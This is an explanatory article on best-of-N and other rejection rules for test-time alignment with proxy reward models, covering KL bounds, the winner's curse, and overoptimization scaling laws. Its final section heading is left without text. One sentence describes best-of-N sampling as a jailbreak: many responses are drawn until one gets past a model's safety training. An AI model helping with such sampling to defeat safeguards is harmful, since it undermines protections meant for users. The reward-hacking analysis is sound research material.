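# Rejection criteria for test-time alignment with a proxy reward model

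## What it means to select answers with a proxy scorer

Test-time alignment, also called inference-time alignment, steers a language model while it is in use, without changing the model. A common way to do this is to draw several answers to the same prompt, score each with a separate model, and apply a rule that decides which answers to keep. The scorer only approximates what people want from an answer, so the more heavily the rule relies on the scores, the more their errors affect which answers are kept.

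*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early large example. It describes a system that answered questions by searching the web. The team's largest model generated 64 answers per question, and the system returned the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred these answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that scored highly with the same scorer, the figure was only 58%. One explanation the team offered is that the scorer was trained mainly on ordinary and selected answers, which may have made it harder to exploit by selection than by training.

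### The reference model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_H, is therefore a product:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H−1)

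Because the picks are random, the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, and some are better than others. The model that supplies the candidates is called the reference model, and π_ref is the distribution of its answers. Its developers have usually already trained it to follow instructions. Selection is limited to the answers this model produces. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 64 will almost never contain it.

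### The reward model and its score

Most scorers are reward models, which developers train on human choices. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links such choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y. When two answers have equal scores, labellers are equally likely to pick either. A one-point gap means they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training recipe, in which developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over a large set of comparisons. The loss is close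 to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows with the gap when the order is wrong.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes no predicted choice. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can also be shifted by a different amount without changing the fit to the data. A score of 2 may therefore mark an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Better tests of the reward model are its accuracy on held-out comparisons and its effect on later behaviour.

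The scorer can also be a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a verifier trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. The selection rules work the same way with either.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The score is a proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality that the selection aims to raise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of software tests as examples of true rewards. Only the proxy is available when the answer is chosen. To measure the gap between the two rewards, experimenters need a stand-in for the true reward, such as an answer key or a stronger "gold" scorer.

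Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trace the imperfection of reward models to two sources: good human labels are scarce, and goals such as helpfulness or safety are hard to express as a number. Selection adds another difficulty because developers fit a reward model to typical answers. Its error may be small on average but large on rare answers, and a strict selection rule favors rare answers with very high scores. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show the result on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from three reference models. As they selected from larger batches, the average score of the selected answer kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

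A numerical true reward may not exist. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that if people supply only comparisons, the data establish only an ordering of the answers. They prefer to measure success by win rate, the probability that a selected answer beats one from a comparison model, with ties counted as half. Huang and colleagues instead use the average true reward and measure the scorer's error as the squared difference between the proxy and true rewards. Doubling every proxy score changes this error but not which answer scores highest, which seems a fair objection to the measure. The doubt about a numerical reward matters most for dialogue and creative writing. When answers are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor, as Sriraman and Block observe.

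### Why select at test time, and what it costs

The plainest reason to select answers with a proxy scorer instead of retraining the model is lack of access. A company that uses a model through an API often cannot retrain it, because the API returns text and hides the model's weights. Schweisthal and colleagues imagine a carmaker that has collected feedback from drivers and wants to adapt an in-car assistant supplied by another firm. Retraining is also expensive, and *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) notes that it scales poorly with model size. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows.

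Another advantage of selection is that its strictness is adjustable. Fine-tuning fixes the balance between raising the score and staying close to the original model, and changing that balance requires another round of training. With a selection rule, an operator can change the strictness from one request to the next, making it less strict where the scorer is weak and stricter where it is reliable.

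Selecting answers at test time adds computation to every request. Sriraman and Block measure this computation by N, the number of samples the system draws from the reference model and scores. With 64 candidates, the system generates and scores 64 answers to show one. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but saves no computation. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed computing budget, a moderate amount of selection was efficient, and that the sensible number of answers grew with the model, from 4 at 760 million parameters to 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion.

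### Four kinds of rejection criterion

A rejection criterion is a rule for deciding whether to keep or discard a candidate. Existing rules fall into four kinds, though some methods combine them.

A relative criterion compares the candidates in a batch. Best-of-N, the rule in the WebGPT experiment, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. An absolute criterion accepts any candidate that scores above a fixed threshold, so the system can draw answers one at a time and stop at the first that passes. A rank-based criterion judges a candidate by where it ranks among all the answers that the reference model might give, for instance whether it is in the top tenth. A random criterion accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on its score, so a mediocre answer is sometimes accepted.

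Suppose the reference model has only four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, each with probability one quarter, and a batch of four happens to contain each answer once. The true rewards are invented. The percentages are the chances that each rule returns each answer.

| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| True reward | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
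| No selection | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Relative: highest score in the batch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Absolute: draw until a score exceeds 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Rank-based: random pick from the top half | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Random: accept with probability equal to the score, else draw again | 9.5% | 19.0% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 0.52 |

The scorer is right about A, B and C but badly wrong about D. Best-of-N returns D and does worse than no selection at all. The absolute and rank-based rules return C half the time, and they do better than best-of-N only because they are laxer. Both would return D every time if the fixed score were raised to 0.7 and the fraction narrowed to the top quarter. At a fixed score of 0.95, the absolute rule accepts nothing, so the system would keep drawing forever without a limit. Best-of-N is not the worst rule in general, because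 if C and D exchanged true rewards, it would do best, with a true reward of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the top half and 0.58 for random acceptance.

The absolute and rank-based rules agree in the table because 0.5 lies in the middle of the four scores. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the scores' offset, so every score could equally be 0.4 higher. The absolute rule would then accept all four answers, while the highest-scoring answer and the top half would not change. Because reward scales vary widely between prompts, *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores rather than at a fixed score. Another remedy is to convert the scores to ranks beforehand. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, assume scores calibrated so that the reference model's answers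 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On that scale, a fixed threshold of 0.9 accepts the top tenth of the reference model's answers.

One random criterion accepts an answer with a probability equal to its score, which works only if scores lie between 0 and 1. Another is soft best-of-N, one of the methods that Khalaf and colleagues study. It draws a batch and picks candidate i with a probability proportional to e^(λ·rᵢ), where rᵢ is the candidate's score. When λ is close to zero, all candidates are about equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. On the batch above, λ = 1 gives an average true reward of 0.51 and λ = 5 gives 0.47. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels, but doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling λ.

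The kind of criterion also affects how much computation and time selection takes. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) compares a threshold with random acceptance for segments of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The threshold reached a slightly higher proxy score (9.01 against 8.71) but needed more model calls (1,137 against 779) and more time (106 minutes against 66). Those scores come from the reward model, so the comparison doesn't establish which answers people would have preferred.

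Combinations are common where waiting time matters. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) draws a first batch of answers and estimates where the batch's best score ranks among the reference model's answers. It stops if that rank is above a threshold and draws a second batch if not. The threshold depends on the compute needed to generate more answers and on the expected delay. With the paper's delay predictor, it falls when the first batch has been slow. Earlier adaptive methods used the same threshold for all requests.

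### Density ratio and KL divergence

Selection turns the reference model's distribution into a new one, π. For a given answer, the density ratio is how many times likelier that answer is after selection than before:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

In the example, picking from the top half gives C and D a ratio of 2 and the others a ratio of 0. Accepting each answer with a probability equal to its score gives A, B, C and D ratios of about 0.38, 0.76, 1.14 and 1.71. Always returning D gives it a ratio of 4.

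The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over selected answers:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log w(y)

It equals zero when selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, it is 0.13 for random acceptance, log 2 ≈ 0.69 for keeping the top half, and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for always returning D. It measures distance but not direction, so a rule that kept the bottom half would also score 0.69.

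The density ratio also affects running time. Exact rejection sampling on whole answers draws answers and discards some of them so that the accepted ones follow the desired distribution exactly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states that the running time of this method scales with the largest density ratio. In the top-half example, the largest ratio is 2 and half of all draws pass, so the system needs two draws on average. For long answers, the largest ratio can be enormous.

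Computing the ratio directly requires the probability of a complete answer, which many APIs do not provide. For best-of-N, Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the fact that the ratio depends only on the answer's rank by score. Anyone who can sample from the model can estimate that rank by drawing more answers and counting how many score lower.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

In the work above, "proxy" refers to a model that scores whole answers. Hammal and colleagues instead use "proxy-based test-time alignment" for methods in which a small aligned model, one that has been through preference training, guides a large model that has not. The large model drafts the next token, and if the token meets a rejection criterion, the small model supplies one instead. The criterion need not use a reward score. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), for example, uses the small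 model's tokens wherever the large model is uncertain.

A faulty scorer can at worst select a bad answer that the reference model generated, whereas a faulty small model adds its own words to the text, and the large model then continues from them.

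## Best-of-N as a rejection rule

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer from each batch of N and rejects the rest. To be accepted, a candidate must score higher than the best of the other N − 1, so the same answer can be accepted in one batch and rejected in another. *WebGPT* calls the method "rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also classes it as a form of rejection sampling.

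A system can run best-of-N one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with the best so far and discards the one with the lower proxy reward. The reward a new answer must beat never falls, and the process ends after N draws, however good or bad the remaining answer is.

### The distribution of the selected answer

The effect of best-of-N is easiest to describe if we replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If no two answers tie and each has a negligible probability, the quantile of an answer drawn at random from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

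A candidate at quantile u passes the test if all N − 1 rivals fall below it. Each rival does so with probability u, so the candidate's chance of passing is u^(N−1). The average of this chance over all candidates is 1/N, because one candidate in N survives. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the density ratio:

w(u) = u^(N−1) / (1/N) = N·u^(N−1)

Before selection, an answer's quantile u is uniformly distributed, so N·u^(N−1) is also the density of the selected answer's quantile. This density peaks at N when u = 1, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as in a single draw. A sampler that accepted single draws with probability u^(N−1) would produce the same distribution and also need N draws on average, but using it would require knowing u for each draw.

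The mean quantile of the selected answer follows by integration:

∫₀¹ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1)

When the proxy reward decides the winner, best-of-N beats a fresh answer from the reference model with probability N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues give an intuitive reason. The N candidates and the fresh answer all come from the reference model, so each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest proxy reward. Best-of-N wins whenever that answer is one of its N candidates.

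The KL divergence is the average of log w(u) over selected answers. The average of log u under the new density is −1/N, which gives:

KL = log N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N

| N | Mean quantile | Largest density ratio | Density ratio of the median answer | Quantile above which answers become likelier | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 16 | 0.0005 | 0.83 | 1.84 |
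| 64 | 0.985 | 64 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.94 | 3.17 |

At N = 4, a median answer has half its original probability. At N = 64 it has practically none, and only the top 6% of answers become more likely. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives bounds for several other distances, including total variation, which is the share of probability that selection moves from some answers to others. By his formula, total variation is at most 0.47, 0.78 and 0.92 for the three rows. The KL rises only with the logarithm of N, so a KL of 10 would take about 60,000 answers per prompt.

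### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if every draw produced it, which happens with probability 2^(−N). The KL therefore never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

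For a model with a finite number of answers and no ties in score, the exact probability of returning answer y is:

π(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. In the earlier example with four equally likely answers, a random batch of four can repeat some answers and miss others. Best-of-4 therefore returns D with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, C with 25%, B with 6% and A with 0.4%. Its KL is 0.59 where the formula gives 0.64, and its win rate by proxy score is 0.78 instead of 0.80.

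Mroueh explains the inequality through a general fact about information: processing two random quantities in the same way can never increase the KL divergence between them. One can generate any answer by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and looking up the answer at that quantile. For the numbers themselves, the KL between the highest of N draws and a single draw is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. The lookup turns many numbers into the same answer, which loses information and can only lower the KL. (Mroueh's proof uses exponential variables where this account uses uniform ones, and it also covers scorers that give several answers the same score.)

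The size of the gap depends on how probable individual answers are. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. With N = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.008. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose even at about 20 draws from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Published comparisons that use this formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves the model, and its true trade-off is at least as good as plotted.

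Someone who knows the selected answer's probability ε under the reference model can compute a better bound. The average of log[(1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε] over selected answers is also an upper bound on the KL, and it stays close to the true value when the batch contains many repeats. The numerator is the chance that the answer appears in the batch at least once. Beirami and colleagues propose a refined version that follows the true KL closely at both extremes. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture, but they have no proof.

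### Only the ranking matters

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation, such as exponentiating every score, leaves the choice unchanged. Rounding can change the choice because it creates ties. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists invariance to strictly increasing transformations among the method's benefits. A fixed threshold and soft best-of-N both lack this invariance.

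The scorer therefore doesn't need to be calibrated. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model for selecting answers only needs to rank them correctly, not predict how often labellers would prefer one to another. Aminian and colleagues add that if the proxy reward is a strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, best-of-N suffers no overoptimization, even if every score is wrong.

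Best-of-N can work without numerical scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs it with a model that only picks the better of two answers. The procedure shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next answer until one remains after N − 1 comparisons. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result if the comparator is consistent, but it does if the comparator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

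Best-of-N ignores the size of the scores, so it cannot reject a whole batch. If all 16 answers to a medical question are wrong, it returns whichever wrong answer scores highest. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trace part of the problem to the training data, because a comparison shows which of two answers a labeller prefers but not whether either is acceptable. They trained a scorer on choices that included rejecting both answers, so that a score of zero marked the threshold for an acceptable answer. In their test, a 270-million-parameter model wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward. The number of unacceptable reviews that the scorer rated acceptable rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the average true reward also rose.

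This was a small test with simulated labellers, but the mechanism is general. If every answer to a prompt is bad and the scorer wrongly passes 5% of them, the best of 32 draws looks acceptable about 81% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw.

The mean quantile and KL derived above don't depend on the scorer's quality either. A scorer that ranked answers by length, with no ties, would give the same figures as one that ranked them by merit.

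### Win rate for a given KL

As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out, formulas for the KL do not show whether best-of-N is the best way to spend it. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, settle the matter for win rate. They look for the distribution that wins most often against the reference model at a fixed KL. Since the win rate equals the mean quantile, the solution is to reweight the reference model by an exponential function of the quantile:

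π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(c·u)

A larger c allows a larger KL. Best-of-N uses the weight u^(N−1) instead, which is nearly the same for high quantiles. Close to u = 1, log u is approximately u − 1, so u^(N−1) is approximately e^((N−1)(u−1)), and for large N almost every selected answer lies in that region. Replacing best-of-N with the optimal rule raises the win rate only slightly. The difference is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal rule wins about 67.6%. At N = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at N = 16 the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

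A second group of results replaces win rate with expected reward. The best distribution at a given KL then weights each answer by e^(β·r), where r is its reward and β sets the strictness. This is also the target distribution of reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N approaches this optimum as answers grow longer, if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Real language models do not draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, again with a reward that adds up along the text.

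In both proofs, N grows exponentially with the length of the answer. At a KL of 0.05 per token, a 500-token answer would need e²⁵ draws, or about 70 billion. The theorems therefore give little direct assurance about batches of 16 or 64 draws.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the match is exact in the simplest setting, a single draw with continuous scores. The reward must have the form b + ((N−1)/β)·log u, which makes e^(β·r) proportional to u^(N−1). Best-of-N is therefore exactly optimal for someone who values answers by the logarithm of their quantile u. On that scale, going from the 10th percentile to the 20th is worth as much as going from the 50th to the 100th. In this sense, best-of-N is better suited to avoiding poor answers than to finding exceptional ones.

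*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used human labellers to compare best-of-N with a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same scorer. When the two methods had equal average scores, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the trained model had moved further from its starting point in KL. It is unclear how much the KL difference matters, since Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect.

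The near-optimality proofs assume that the score used to select the answer also measures success. With a learned scorer, N/(N+1) is the win rate as measured by that scorer. For the best of 64 it is 98.5%, while the win rate from human judges in the WebGPT experiment was 68%. Scorer error may not explain the whole gap, because people disagree with one another and even a perfect scorer could not win every comparison. When the scorer is imperfect, Sriraman and Block find that best-of-N is still optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, whereas Huang and colleagues find that it is suboptimal for average true reward.

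### Origin and current use

Best-of-N was first used in this literature to test scorers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* selected from up to 2,048 summaries generated by a 1.3-billion-parameter model to see how well each scorer performed under heavy selection, and called the method an inefficient way to optimise. A year later, WebGPT used it to produce its answers.

Best-of-N is still used to test reward models, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It is also used to make training data. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) partly on best-of-N outputs, and *BrowserAgent* (2025) uses a similar method for a web-browsing agent, which attempts each task several times and is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring attempts. Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-N directly, so the N draws happen during training and each user request needs only one. Training on the highest-scoring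 answers alone improved the model only marginally, so their method also uses the lowest-scoring answer in each set of N.

Aminian and colleagues (2026) describe best-of-N as a common baseline for methods that use more computation at test time. They also list it as an effective jailbreaking technique, in which an attacker samples many responses until one gets past a model's safety training.

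## How reliance on an imperfect scorer lowers true quality

Best-of-N raises the proxy reward of the selected answer even when the scorer is inaccurate, but its effect on the true reward depends on the scorer's errors. The selected answer may be worse than its score indicates but still better than one drawn without selection, which is called the winner's curse. Stricter selection can also make the answers worse, which is called overoptimization. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

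### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the winning bid is usually too high. Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-N, where the highest-scoring answer in a batch tends to be one that the scorer has overrated.

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if we select the response with the highest proxy reward out of 16, its proxy reward averages 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. True reward and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of that score. The selected response therefore has an average true reward of about 1.25, which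 the proxy overestimates by another 1.25.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If both parts are normal and independent and the error averages zero, an answer with proxy reward s has an expected true reward of:

μ + (s − μ) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Here μ is the average true reward of the reference model's answers. The fraction is the same at every score, so with this kind of error the true reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. At N = 1,000 the winner has an average proxy reward of 4.58 and a true reward of 2.29. The overestimate grows from 1.25 at N = 16 to 2.29, but the answer is much better.

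The noise still lowers the true quality of the selected answer. At N = 16, best-of-N would select an answer with a true quality of 1.77 using a perfect scorer, but only 0.79 using a scorer whose errors had twice the standard deviation. Halving every score would correct the overestimate but not recover this loss, since best-of-N uses only the ranking.

### How stricter selection can make answers worse

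The table shows the average true reward of the selected answer for three invented scorers. The "normal error" column is the case above. In the "rare huge errors" column, the scorer is exact except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, gets between 100 and 1,000 extra points. In the last column, the top-scoring 2% of answers are worthless, and every other answer's true reward equals its score quantile u. True reward runs from 0 to 1 in the last column and is measured in standard deviations in the other two.

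| N | Normal error | Rare huge errors | Wrong about the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.20 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

When the scorer makes rare but huge errors, selection works well until batches start to contain answers with inflated scores. The answer with the most inflated score then wins, and this inflation is unrelated to quality, so by N = 5,000 the true reward is back near that of a single draw. When the scorer is wrong about the top 2%, the true reward falls far below that of a single draw, because the worst answers get the highest scores. At N = 64, 73% of batches contain at least one of these misjudged answers.

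Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about huge errors. They accept every answer whose score exceeds a threshold t and ask what happens to the average true reward as t grows. It returns to the reference model's average under four premises:

- The error is independent of the true reward.
- The true reward has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential", a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
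- Very high true rewards are much rarer than equally large errors. Formally, t^p × P(true > t) / P(error > t) must go to zero for some p above 1.

A very high score could come from an excellent answer or an enormous scoring error. Under these premises, the error is by far the more likely cause, so a very high score carries almost no information about quality.

A companion theorem shows that the average true reward of accepted answers grows without bound if the error is independent of the true reward, the error has a thin tail (one that shrinks faster than any exponential), and the true reward has no upper limit. Normally distributed errors meet the tail condition.

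Neither theorem applies as stated when scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A bounded error cannot be subexponential, and a bounded true reward has an upper limit. The error is also not independent of the true reward, because a scorer cannot overrate an answer whose true reward is 1 or underrate one whose true reward is 0. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly selects the answers with the highest scores, and the true reward approaches the average for those answers. Bounding the scores therefore does not prevent a decline in true reward, as the last column of the table shows. Every reward model is bounded, because it has only finitely many possible input texts. Kwa and colleagues count errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large values and follow a heavy-tailed curve over that range.

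They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normal. It was unclear whether its scores on random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340), so no feasible batch would contain it. Thin-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are thin-tailed too.

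If the errors are thin-tailed, something else must explain the declines that other researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence premise fails. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal and the scorer is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average. For middling answers it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has thin tails. Accepting scores above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74, but accepting only scores above 3 gives 0.34, because most answers with such scores are middling ones that got lucky. (At extreme thresholds the average creeps up toward 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which overlooks that the rule still favors the better middling answers.)

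The same mechanism applies when answers are either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It shows that true performance can fall even with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers make up 63% of those scoring above 0, 50% of those above 2 and only 6% of those above 4, so stricter selection favors incorrect answers even though correct ones score higher on average.

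Limiting the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't guarantee protection against an imperfect scorer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL, by giving slightly more probability to answers with enormous scores. If the tails are thin, a small KL divergence does limit how far the average can move.

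### Gao and colleagues' scaling law

Tracing the whole curve of true reward against strictness with human labels is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human choices, in place of people as the "gold" scorer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The team kept a tenth of these labels for validation and trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then selected answers with each proxy scorer and scored those answers with the gold scorer.

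For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and disappears at twice that distance. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL, which requires far more samples in best-of-N. For example, if the gain peaks at N = 19, where the KL is about 2, it disappears at about N = 8,100, where the KL is about 8. The team chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

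*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the square root of the KL appears. If the reference model's true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no selection rule with a KL of K can raise the average true reward by more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. For best-of-N at N = 16, this limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect scorer achieves 1.77σ.

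Larger proxy scorers gave higher peak gold scores and had a smaller β, so the curve bent less. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. The size of the reference model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

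According to Gao and colleagues, ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. They attribute the curve's downward bend mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer may learn from typical answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length in answers that are already too long. This is an interpretation of the fit, but their formula for normally distributed noise partly supports it, because such noise alone could not make the curve fall.

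The experiment used GPT-3 models, so its numbers should not be applied to current systems. Its gold scorer also had the same architecture as the proxies and, unlike a human labeller, gave labels without noise. The design is still useful, and later teams have repeated it with other models.

### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Papers still usually describe best-of-N performance as rising and then falling as N grows, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is one example. Huang et al. and Schweisthal et al. found this pattern on GSM8K, where an answer key replaces the gold scorer.

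Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy scorers with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger reward model, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons with either no label noise or 25% label noise. They tested each scorer on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. When the scorer conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select among the answers.

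A more controlled test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. With only the top 5% reversed, a softened selection rule with a well-chosen strictness beat ordinary best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50. The proxy's average accuracy would look excellent, since it is exact for 95% of answers.

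Aouad and colleagues used much larger models. Their gold scorer has 70 billion parameters, their proxy scorers have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the answers come from a 4-billion-parameter model. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the N that gave the highest gold score. The gain at that N grew roughly with √(log M), so each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of training data.

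For the smallest proxy without label noise, the √(log M) curve explains 99.2% of the variation and a log M curve explains 99.0%, too close to choose between them. The advantage of √(log M) is clearer for larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or to √M fits much worse. The result also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser.

Their theory ties the useful amount of selection to the amount of data. In a simplified model where a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed:

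σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL cannot raise this limit. The KL of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the useful N grows roughly in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. Nobody knows p for a real system, so we cannot use the formula to choose N, but it gives a reason to retune N after retraining the scorer on more data.

The bound concerns how much information the comparisons contain and doesn't imply that true quality will fall. A scorer equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons would have no winner's curse in this model, and stricter selection would at worst bring no further gain. True quality falls in experiments because the scorers extrapolate badly from their data.

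### The hacking threshold and its four regimes

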